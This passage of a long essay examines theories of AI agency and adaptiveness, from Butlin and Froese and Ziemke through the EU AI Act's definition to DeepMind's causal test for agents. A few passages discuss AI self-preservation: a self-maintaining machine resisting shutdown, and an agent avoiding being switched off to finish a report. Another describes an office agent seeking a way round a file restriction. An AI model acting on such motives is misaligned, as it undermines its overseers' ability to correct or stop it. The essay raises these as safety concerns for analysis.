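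The philosopher Patrick Butlin does not require this. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning to imitate given answers are not. Both kinds learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but reinforcement learning is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how useful an output is for doing well later. An image classifier is not rewarded for how its label for one picture affects the next, whereas a chess program can learn to give up a pawn because of what happens ten moves later.

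Butlin applied this idea to language models in *The agency in language agents*. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on the debate, he counts something as an agent if its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain its outputs. The system has to modify itself, in response to information about goals, so that it becomes more likely to reach them over several steps of interaction. The slides give his verdicts on four kinds of system:

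- A basic chatbot without further training is borderline, because it depends on whether in-context learning is systematic enough.
- A chatbot trained on human ratings, such as ChatGPT, is an agent, with the reservation that the training rewarded single answers rather than whole conversations.
- Smallville's characters are agents, because their memories, reflections and lists of goals let them learn what works.
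- Reflexion, a system that writes down why an attempt failed and reads the note before trying again, is clearly an agent.

The last two verdicts fit the boundary around a model and its harness, since the self-modification happens in the stored notes. The verdict on ChatGPT is harder to accept, because its sensitivity to instrumental value operated while the company was adjusting the weights, which stay fixed in use. Butlin can answer that the earlier training still explains the outputs, just as natural selection among a bacterium's ancestors explains why its receptors lead it to food. But in that case, the system that modified itself included the company's training program as well as the model.

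Butlin thinks that being an agent leaves some questions about goals open. The slides report that he denies that Smallville's characters have desires, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters' reflections revise only their memories. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini think such agents plausibly do have desires, and they propose a test to avoid attributing desires to everything. By this test, something lacks a mind if all its behaviour is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about that behaviour. A puppet fails. So does a corporation, although it has the best claim to viability limits, because its actions depend on its employees' beliefs. Language agents pass, and so may have minds, because no designer had beliefs about their particular outputs.

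### A mathematical theory of agency and intelligence

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, accept that language models are agents but deny that they are intelligent. Their preprint represents an interaction by the present state *S*, the action *A* and the next state *S*′, and measures how closely the three are linked:

*P* = *MI*(*S*, *A*; *S*′) / (*H*(*S*) + *H*(*A*) + *H*(*S*′))

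*H* is uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an *H* of 1. *MI* is the number of bits by which knowing the state and action reduces uncertainty about what happens next. A system has agency if it meets three conditions:

- Choice: the state does not completely determine the action.
- Effect: the action makes a difference to the next state.
- Asymmetry: predicting the next state from the present state and action leaves a different amount of uncertainty from working backwards.

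Intelligence also requires learning, monitoring *P*, and adapting, which here means changing what the system can observe, do and bring about. Hafez and colleagues accept that language models learn, but say they neither monitor *P* nor adapt, because the models do not calculate *P*, and designers or users set their vocabulary and other limits.

The conditions for agency admit too much, because a device that tosses a coin to decide whether to press a lamp's switch meets them. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off at the start, then its state, the action and the next state each have an uncertainty of 1 bit. The first two determine the third, so *MI* is 1 and *P* is 1/3. The device has choice, because the lamp does not determine the toss, and it has an effect, because pressing the switch changes the lamp. It also has asymmetry. Predicting forwards leaves no uncertainty, but inferring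 backwards leaves 1 bit, because a lamp that is now on could have been on and left alone, or off and switched on.

If agency requires randomness, a language model loses its agency when a user sets it always to pick the most probable token, because the input text then determines its answer. The model may work just as well or better with this setting, so randomness seems to be the wrong requirement.

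The denial of intelligence also depends on where the system's boundary is set. In experiments by Hafez and colleagues, a separate monitor that tracked *P* and related measures detected 89% of disturbances to a simulated running robot, compared with 44% for a monitor that tracked the robot's rewards. They propose adding such a monitor to AI systems but have not yet tested whether it can correct the problems it finds. Self-monitoring could therefore come from the harness, with the weights unchanged. Agents may also already have some of the third ability. In one harness, Astra wrote new programs for its maze game and checked their predictions, which changed what it could do. People don't consciously calculate *P* either, so it is hard to say which people would meet a requirement for this particular quantity.

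### Jaeger and colleagues on relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, reject all such attempts because they think agency is not a form of computation. Any real situation has indefinitely many features, so an organism has to pick out the ones that matter before it can solve a problem. What matters depends on its goals, and they argue that only a system that has to keep making itself, and dies if it fails, has goals of its own. An algorithm works in a "small world" where someone has already defined the problem. On their view, it never has to work out what is relevant, so machines can only imitate agency.

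Adding a harness with memory and tools does not change this conclusion, because these only add more computation. A company contains agents only because its employees are organisms.

The argument combines a claim about behaviour with a claim about ownership. Jaeger and colleagues say that algorithms cannot "truly improvise" or solve problems that their rules do not already cover. As a prediction about performance, this looks doubtful after ARC-AGI-3, where Astra received no instructions and had to find out what counted as winning. They can correctly reply that the games are still small worlds that someone designed. But if they explain every success by saying the situation was secretly well defined, no performance could count against their claim.

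The claim about ownership avoids this problem because it is not a prediction about how well machines will do. The claim is that a machine's purposes come from outside it, which is also why Dodig-Crnkovic calls a machine's intelligence derivative. This is a reasonable description of present language models. But it would follow that agency can't be computational only if no computing system could ever have to maintain itself.

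### A machine that has to keep itself going

Froese and Ziemke asked what it would take to build such a system. They wrote in 2009 about robots, not language models, and set out two requirements:

1. Constitutive autonomy: the system is a network of processes that depend on one another to continue and together mark the system off as a unit, under conditions that would otherwise break it up.
2. Adaptivity: the system regulates itself and its relation to its surroundings relative to its viability limits, in Di Paolo's sense.

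Both are necessary for anything to matter to the system, they argue, but perhaps not sufficient.

The second requirement isn't enough on its own, because an engineer can supply the limits. Froese and Ziemke discuss an imaginary robot that has to keep moving about a table without falling off. An engineer could add a rule that it must stay on the left half, but crossing the middle would matter only to the engineer, not to the robot.

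The first requirement excludes every robot that stays the same robot when switched off. It excludes language models for the same reason, since a company could store a model's weights for a year and restart the model with nothing lost. Making an agent earn money to pay for its computing would do little to meet the requirement, because an agent that ran out of money would stop but its files would survive.

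A machine that met both requirements would be quite unlike a computer. Its parts would wear out or disperse unless its own activity kept replacing them, and it would act when that activity was in danger of failing. Engineers could not build it directly, because then its identity would come from them. They would have to create conditions in which it formed itself, which Froese and Ziemke call the hard problem of enactive AI. Artificial evolution doesn't solve this problem, since it has to start with individuals to select from. Veloz (2025), in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, suggests using materials, possibly partly biological, that process information and repair themselves through the same process. Enactivists disagree about whether a computer simulation of such a system could itself be such a system.

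The machine might be very robust because it would maintain its whole organisation, whereas the homeostat protected the positions of its magnets but not the switches it used to do so. The machine would also be harder to control, because the second requirement would lead it to resist being switched off if that would destroy it and it could detect the danger.

Present models have no metabolism to maintain, but that is limited reassurance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that staying in operation can help a system achieve some other objective, although not every capable system has to seek it. For example, an agent told to finish a report by Friday may have a reason to avoid being switched off on Thursday.

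### Whether origin and metabolism matter

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. Someone who reads a rain forecast and takes an umbrella draws a conclusion from a representation of the world, without seeing any rain. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models can make this kind of inference, and that a functionalist would find it hard to deny that they are agents. Veloz adds that an alien visitor who watched people and machines read, write and plan would find no major difference between them.

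Much like Dodig-Crnkovic, Veloz answers that the similarity hides a difference in where goals come from, because a machine learning system's material existence does not depend on whether it reaches its target.

The functionalist has the better argument about how intelligent a system is. A proof is correct whether or not its author needs to eat, and a student's exam mark doesn't depend on whether her parents chose the subject. The origin of a skill can still be useful evidence. Chollet objected to crediting machines with intelligence for skill that their developers had "bought" because such skill might not carry over to new tasks, and researchers can test that without asking about metabolism.

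Equal performance does not show whose goals a system is pursuing. The origin of a system's goals may also help to predict what it does when its instructions run out. A starving bacterium needs food whether or not anyone has given it a task, whereas a language model with no clear instruction continues in whatever way its training has made likely. But a functionalist can treat self-maintenance as one more function, which a machine might have or lack. Froese and Ziemke define constitutive autonomy by how processes depend on one another and do not restrict it to any particular material, so their disagreement with functionalists is mostly about which functions an agent needs. A theory has to reject the functionalist's principle only if it requires living matter or rules out self-maintenance in any computing system.

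Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a language model is an autonomous agent, but they warn against concluding that it is therefore harmless, because treating models as mere statistical machinery leads people to overlook what they can do. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a system's effects depend on what it can do, which actions it is allowed to take, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. Most of these are facts about the harness and the people around the model. The accountant's model can give her bad advice when all it can do is answer questions, but the same model, with the same weights, could empty her clients' bank accounts if it had access to them.

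## Adaptiveness in the legal definition of an AI system

If a law covered only adaptive systems, lawmakers would have to decide whether the accountant's model is adaptive, since its answers change during a conversation while its weights stay the same. Several lawmakers have included adaptivity in their definitions of AI, but they meant different things by it. The European Union (EU) wrote it into binding law as an optional feature, so a system can count as AI without being adaptive.

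### Three wordings

The UK Government's 2023 white paper, *AI regulation*, characterised AI by two properties, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of giving it a rigid legal definition. JD Supra notes that the government had already used both properties in a July 2022 policy paper. The white paper calls AI systems adaptive because developers train them, "once or continually", to find patterns that people often cannot easily see, and because they often develop abilities that their programmers did not foresee. It calls them autonomous if they can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. The government chose these properties because they make AI difficult to regulate. Adaptivity makes a system's results hard to explain, and autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for them.

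The word "once" means that a system can count as adaptive even if nothing about it changes after training, as with the white paper's example of an image generator that has learned from pictures on the internet. Adaptivity here therefore describes how a system came about. Another example, a customer service chatbot, may also become more personal as it learns from each conversation.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its own definition of an AI system in November 2023 and explained the revision in a memorandum, OECD (2024). The new definition states that AI systems differ in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. The OECD had in mind systems that continue to evolve in use, such as recommender systems that adjust to a person's tastes and voice recognition that adjusts to a speaker. It specified that the variation is between different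 systems because an earlier phrase could have suggested that a single system's autonomy and adaptiveness rise and fall over time.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system. Under Article 3(1), such a system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

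| Text | What adaptivity means | Does a model that never changes after training have it? | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper | Having learned from data, in training or later | Yes | Yes, as one of two characteristics |
| OECD definition | Continuing to change after deployment | No | No |
| AI Act | Learning while in use | No | No |

### What "may" does

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the Act's wording. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and formally issued the guidelines on 29 July. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

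In the guidelines, adaptiveness means "self-learning capabilities" that allow a system to change its behavior while in use. The changed system may give a different result for the same input. This is learning, the second sense of adapting, but only learning that happens after deployment.

A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question in two ways although nothing in it has changed, so a tester would have to compare how often it gives each answer. The tester would also have to decide what counts as the input. The accountant's model adapts within minutes if the input is only her latest message, but it is not adaptive if the input is the whole conversation, since the same conversation always produces the same probabilities. The guidelines don't settle any of this, but nothing in the definition depends on it.

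The European Commission reads "may" literally, so a system can meet the definition with or without self-learning capabilities. Deleting the adaptiveness clause would therefore not change which systems count as AI systems. The clause's only use may be to stop a company from arguing that the Act no longer covers a product because the product keeps changing.

The EU definition instead uses inference and autonomy to separate AI systems from other software. The autonomy requirement is easy to meet, since a system only has to be able to produce an output that no person has exactly specified. Inference depends largely on how developers built the system, which must involve either machine learning or reasoning from encoded knowledge. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails and then stayed fixed qualifies. For systems of this kind, the EU's inference requirement is much the same as what the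 UK calls adaptivity. But an old medical expert system made of rules that doctors supplied also qualifies, though it never learned anything.

### Systems the guidelines leave out

A thermostat falls outside the definition because it only carries out a rule that people wrote. Ashby's homeostat probably does too, since the guidelines exclude "classical heuristics", which include trial and error without learning from data. Whether a system is alive makes no difference, because the guidelines accept even biological systems as machines if they provide computing capacity.

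Some excluded systems do adjust themselves, such as a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission excludes them because such adjustments improve computing performance and do not change a decision-making model "in an intelligent way", but this phrase leaves "intelligent" undefined. Another excluded system predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. It adapts very slightly, since its forecast changes with each day's data, yet the frozen spam filter is covered even though it does not adapt at all.

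The exclusions also fit poorly with the rest of the guidelines. The guidelines list search methods among the techniques that make something an AI system, yet they exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves with a hand-written scoring rule. They also count many years of use as a sign that a system does only "basic data processing", though this describes the system's history rather than how it works. These problems make the definition weak by Carnap's test of exactness.

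Lawyers at the firm Linklaters make a similar complaint in Conventus Law's *EU*, writing that the guidelines leave "plenty of grey". But they doubt that this matters much in practice. The Act's main duties apply to a few narrow categories, and the technology in those categories will often clearly be an AI system. The Commission itself expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. This is a fair defence, because a loose definition does less damage when other tests determine who has duties and what those duties are.

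### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended many parts of the Act but did not change the definition of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the wording of Article 3(1) unchanged.

The amendments delay the duties on high-risk systems, whose uses could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Neither the rule nor the recital that explains it specifies whether a system's continued learning can count as a change of design.

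A new annex lists the types of AI that outside assessors can apply to certify, including "AI systems that learn from their environment". Agents come under a separate code for emerging technologies. These codes show which assessors are competent to check a system and do not rank systems by danger.

### Duties on systems that keep learning

Adaptiveness has legal consequences once a system is high-risk. Under Article 15 of the Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs ("feedback loops").

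Change also matters to the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before sale. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act). For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 adds that changes the developer fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

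The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has a similar arrangement. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

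### A diagnostic tool in two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals buy the same program for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays. The program's weights stay fixed at the first hospital, while at the second it retrains every three months on that hospital's own records.

Each hospital X-rays 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. The program flags 80 of those 100, along with 300 healthy people, and doctors order a more detailed scan only for the patients it flags. The scans confirm 80 cancers. The other 20 patients with cancer are recorded as healthy, at least until they fall ill. According to the records, the program found 80 cancers out of 80, although it found 80 out of 100.

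The program at the first hospital will keep missing similar tumours at about the same rate. The program at the second hospital trains on 20 X-rays of tumours labelled "healthy", so next time it may miss 25, and the records will again show a perfect result. Article 15 addresses this kind of feedback loop.

A good plan could break the loop. The manufacturer might commit to scanning a random sample of unflagged patients and including their results in the training data. It might also test every new version on 2,000 stored X-rays with known diagnoses, and release only versions that find at least as many cancers as the one the assessors approved. Retraining within these limits would not require a new assessment in the EU. If retraining led the program to start diagnosing heart disease, its purpose would have changed and it would need a new assessment. The limits are external, like the homeostat's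 45-degree mark, but that is an advantage here because the plan is meant to keep the program within a range that people have checked.

Fixed weights do not make the first hospital's program safe. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces sharper images, the program may become less accurate even though it has not changed, while the retrained program may adjust. The rule on substantial modifications also applies if the manufacturer replaces the fixed weights with better ones from its own laboratory, and FDA plans can cover updates that the manufacturer's staff make by hand. In both legal systems, then, the main trigger is a change after approval, whether a person or the program makes it. This is sensible because an assessment is evidence only about the version that the assessors saw and the changes they considered.

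### Compute and capability

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The heaviest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

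A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about thirty times as many as GPT-3's training took. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as test results and number of users.

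Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A developer can calculate this number before training begins, but nobody can say in advance how much a system will change in use.

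Companies also can't easily avoid a threshold of this kind by freezing a model. If the heaviest duties applied only to systems that learn after deployment, most of today's leading language models would be exempt, and a company whose model did learn could make it exempt by switching the learning off. The model would keep nearly all the abilities that made it worth regulating. This seems to me the decisive argument against using adaptiveness to decide which systems these duties apply to.

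But training compute doesn't measure how much a model changes after its initial training. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold, that updates its weights every day using another 10²⁰. Even if regulators counted every update, the model would take 90,000 days, or nearly 250 years, to reach 10²⁵. It would have changed drastically by then, possibly within the first month. The very small models that worry Hintze fall even further below the threshold.

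Training compute also does not reflect changes to the harness. Better memory features greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any further training. The capability test can take such changes into account, because the Act lets the Commission designate a model on grounds that include how adaptable it is in learning new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. Adaptability here is closer to flexible response than to the self-learning of Article 3(1), so the Act uses two senses of adapting for two different purposes.

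The high-risk rules cover part of what the compute threshold misses, because they depend on use and apply equally to small and large programs in a hospital. The gap is widest for an agent that does ordinary office work on a small model and stores what it learns in notes. Its use may not be on the high-risk list, and its model is below the threshold. If the model were larger, its developer would have the heavier duties, but those duties concern the model and its risks, while much of what has changed in the agent since last month is in a file of notes on a customer's computer.

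## A causal test for agents used in AI safety research

The AI Act judges a system by how developers built it, what people use it for and how much computing its training took. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind propose an experiment instead. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions) if its actions had different effects on the world.

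A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition allows any kind of adaptation. The firm might learn over several years or respond flexibly in an afternoon, as long as its policy depends on the effects of its actions.

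Safety researchers often diagram an AI system's decisions and goals to work out whether it has an incentive to do harm. A wrong diagram can make a risky design look safe, so Kenton and colleagues wanted a way to check these diagrams.

### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B even when everything else stays fixed. A barometer often falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, so no arrow runs from the barometer to the storm. Arrows run from air pressure to both. Forcing a variable to take a value, as with the needle, is called an intervention.

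Such a graph shows that the needle depends on air pressure, but not how. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism, which represents how the variable depends on its causes. The needle's mechanism includes the barometer's calibration. Recalibrating a barometer doesn't change how air pressure produces storms, and mechanisms in physical systems are usually independent in this way. Agents are the exception, because their mechanisms depend on other mechanisms. How a firm sets prices, for example, depends on how its customers respond to prices, so an arrow runs from the customers' mechanism to the firm's.

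### A mouse on the ice

The simplest example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

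*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, *q* falls to 0.1 and the two chances swap. A mouse that has had enough trials to notice will then start choosing left. It will also switch if *q* stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25.

An experimenter who had no idea what the mouse wanted could find out in four steps:

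1. Pick two variables, hold all the others fixed and change one of the pair. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms. Here, arrows run to the mouse's policy from the slipperiness of the ice and from the placing of the cheese.
2. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its chance of cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Nothing further depends on getting the cheese, so that response cannot be explained away in the same manner.
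3. Make the choice itself useless, for instance by moving the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. It stops responding to the placing of the cheese, so it had been choosing for the sake of the result.
4. Label the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal, because the arrow between their mechanisms passed both checks.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents choose perfectly after every change and that experimenters can alter any mechanism as they like. Real animals and AI systems will not meet these conditions exactly. The procedure also wrongly treats a person and a helper robot as a single agent when they share the same goal.

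### Thermostats and frozen networks

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the modified heater. Ashby's homeostat, which changed its own settings when he reversed a connection, is probably an agent by itself.

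They say much the same about networks trained by reinforcement learning. For example, developers might train a network to steer a cart to a charging point and then freeze its weights. If someone later swaps two wires so that the command for left turns the wheels right, the cart will drive away from the charging point. If the developers swap the wires before training instead, the network will learn the opposite commands and the cart will arrive. So the frozen network fails the test, but the network together with its training process passes. The causal diagram has an arrow from the steering to the network's policy only if the experimenter intervenes early enough for training to respond.

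Kenton and colleagues think the process that made a system often belongs in the analysis, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it, as *E. coli* gets useful receptors from natural selection. Including the training process helps explain why the cart heads for the charging point, but it is a poor way to predict what the cart will do tomorrow if someone swaps the wires tonight, because training is over. Whether to include the training process should depend on whether it will still be running when the change happens.

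*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves out how a system was made. A researcher using its approach looks for a consistent way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a POMDP, a decision problem in which the solver can observe only part of the situation. This avoids arguments about designers, but even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing its surroundings. Such a machine has no actions whose effects anyone could change, so the causal test excludes it.

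Large language models are harder to classify than the cart. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra had to find out what the controls did, and its play then depended on what it had found. Kenton and colleagues measure the mouse's policy after it has learned. If we likewise measure Astra's policy after it has worked out a game, the policy depends on what its actions do, so the model with its notes and harness would seem to pass the test, although its weights presumably stayed fixed. One could reply that Astra has a single unchanging policy, a rule that picks each move from everything it has seen so far. Both descriptions are accurate, so the verdict depends on how much of the past counts as input to the policy.

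### What an adaptable system has to know

Two theorems connect adaptation with knowledge of the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that makes near-optimal decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment, without retraining. They prove that its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal graph of that environment, including the probabilities. The reconstruction is exact if the decisions are optimal, but as the decisions get worse, its errors grow and it may miss weak causal links.

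The proof finds the points at which the system changes its decision. Suppose that carrying an umbrella reduces comfort by 0.3 units and getting wet reduces it by 1. A sensible system takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 30%. An experimenter then tells the system that a machine will keep the day dry with probability *m* and otherwise leave the weather unchanged, and raises *m* until the system leaves the umbrella at home. If it switches at *m* = 0.5, half of the natural chance of rain must equal 30%, so the system is acting on a natural chance of 60%. Richens and Everitt extend this method to many variables, including ones that the system cannot observe.

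The theorem has several conditions:

- The system knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it would also need if the change were a surprise.
- The set of changes covers every relevant variable in the environment, as well as random mixtures of changes.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The decision doesn't affect the environment. The theorem therefore covers a doctor who assesses a patient's risk, but not a driver or a chess player.

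Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable has no effect on which decision is best. Richens and Everitt expect that the restriction on decisions can be dropped. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends the result to decisions that affect the environment ("even under mediation").

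Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the system's goals instead of its environment, and they do allow its actions to have effects. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the system can observe and reach from any other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. A goal may have several stages, such as reaching the kitchen and then the hall, or may offer alternatives. The system must succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible system at every goal with up to *n* stages. Its policy then determines an estimate of every probability *P* in the environment, with an error of at most

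√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If an event has a probability of one half and a system succeeds 90% as often as the best one, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with up to 51 stages and about 0.03 for goals with up to 501.

This proof uses choices between incompatible goals. Before a robot pushes a sticky door ten times, we could have it choose between the goal that the door opens at least six times and the goal that it opens at most five times. We can tell from a competent robot's choice whether the door opens on more or less than about 55% of pushes, and further choices narrow the range. The method fails for systems that pursue only goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that we may be unable to infer anything about the probabilities from the choices of even a perfect system of this kind, so it need not have learned them.

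Ashby and Roger Conant made a similar claim in 1970, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof establishes much less, and that under it even a regulator that does the same thing in every state counts as a model.

The new theorems also prove less than their titles may suggest. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems show that the information is present in the policy, but not that the system uses it to plan. Chollet's imagined program, which looks up a stored response to each situation, would satisfy both theorems if its store were large and accurate enough. The theorems are still useful for overseeing a system, because a model extracted from its choices might help predict what its plans would do.

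Neither theorem requires a system to be an agent by the causal test. Both would apply to a frozen network if its input described the new situation or goal. The cart's network could qualify if it received a message that left and right had been swapped and had learned to use such messages. A system can therefore contain a detailed model of the world even if Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent.

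### Agents or devices

The causal test requires interventions, which can be expensive or dangerous. An older test needs only a record of behaviour. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act reasonably given them. For Dennett, we are right to treat something as an agent when this helps us predict or explain its behaviour.

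Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the idea into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways: as a device, by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent, by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start,

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and *D* is the same average over the device descriptions. If *A* is one in a thousand and *D* is one in a hundred thousand, the probability that the system is an agent is about 99%.

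They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions linked each move to the previous one and to whatever was in the square ahead. The agent descriptions assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons.

| Path of the triangle | Better described as | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
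| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path counts as stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely have led there. When the triangle changed its target halfway, Orseau and colleagues still calculated that it was more likely to be an agent than not, once they allowed for occasional changes of goal.

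Thermostats are a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The verdict is different for a network like the one that suggests moves, without looking ahead, in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Describing it as a device would take a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of what it does. But such a network would generally fail the causal test once its weights are frozen.

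The two tests give different results because they concern different circumstances. As long as the rules of Go stay the same, we can predict the network's moves quite well by assuming that it wants to win. If the rules changed so that the smaller territory won, the network would still play for the larger one, and predictions based on a desire to win would fail. Orseau and colleagues' test is therefore more useful for predicting what a system will do in familiar conditions, while the causal test is more useful for finding out whether its behaviour would still serve the goal in new ones.

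Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the older test. First, a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision behaves so simply that mentioning a goal doesn't shorten its description. Second, the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The second objection is correct in general, because no record of past behaviour can show how a system would have acted if its actions had had other effects. But the rock is perhaps not the best example, since "it stays where it is" is already a very short description of it as a device.

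Orseau and colleagues also accept that their probability is subjective. It depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how likely each one seems in advance, much as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the choice of reference computer.

### Agency relative to a frame

The result of the causal test also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, and so whether its readings are correct. An observer who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings will find that the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. An observer who leaves out the blueprint will find that the thermometer is the decision, and one who leaves out the readings will conclude that the goal was to produce that particular thermometer.

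Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make this a general claim. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency and argue that nobody can apply them without four prior commitments, which together they call a frame:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a set of variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
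- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones
- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting

The third commitment is necessary because any behaviour fits some goal. We could say that a broken thermostat's goal is to always set the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. A goal that values all outcomes equally fits any behaviour. On the fourth commitment, Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs, such as Astra's single unchanging policy, is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts.

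Abel and colleagues show that judging whether a system is an agent requires a frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports, because a purpose can make some frames better than others. Speed is also relative to a frame, but railway speed limits are still meaningful. The limits apply to speed relative to the track, because that speed matters in a derailment. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a guide.

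In AI safety research, the purpose of a test largely determines which boundary, variables and timescale to use. Suppose a company wants to know whether its office agent will look for a way round a new restriction on sending files. The boundary should include the model, the harness and the stored notes, because all of them will be in use. The variables should include the restriction, the agent's actions and whether the files arrive. Changes within a single job count as adapting, because the agent could do harm in that time. Once the company has made these choices, it can test by experiment whether the agent changes its behaviour.

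A safety criterion can therefore still be useful if it is relative to a frame, but people have to state the frame, and regulators would need to fix it before anyone runs the test. Otherwise a company could get the result it wanted by testing the weights without the harness, or by stopping the experiment before the agent had time to adapt. An honest tester can also go wrong by leaving out the variable that the system really pursues. The tester then mistakes an intermediate step for the goal, as with the thermometer, and the system may behave unexpectedly once that step no longer leads to its real goal.

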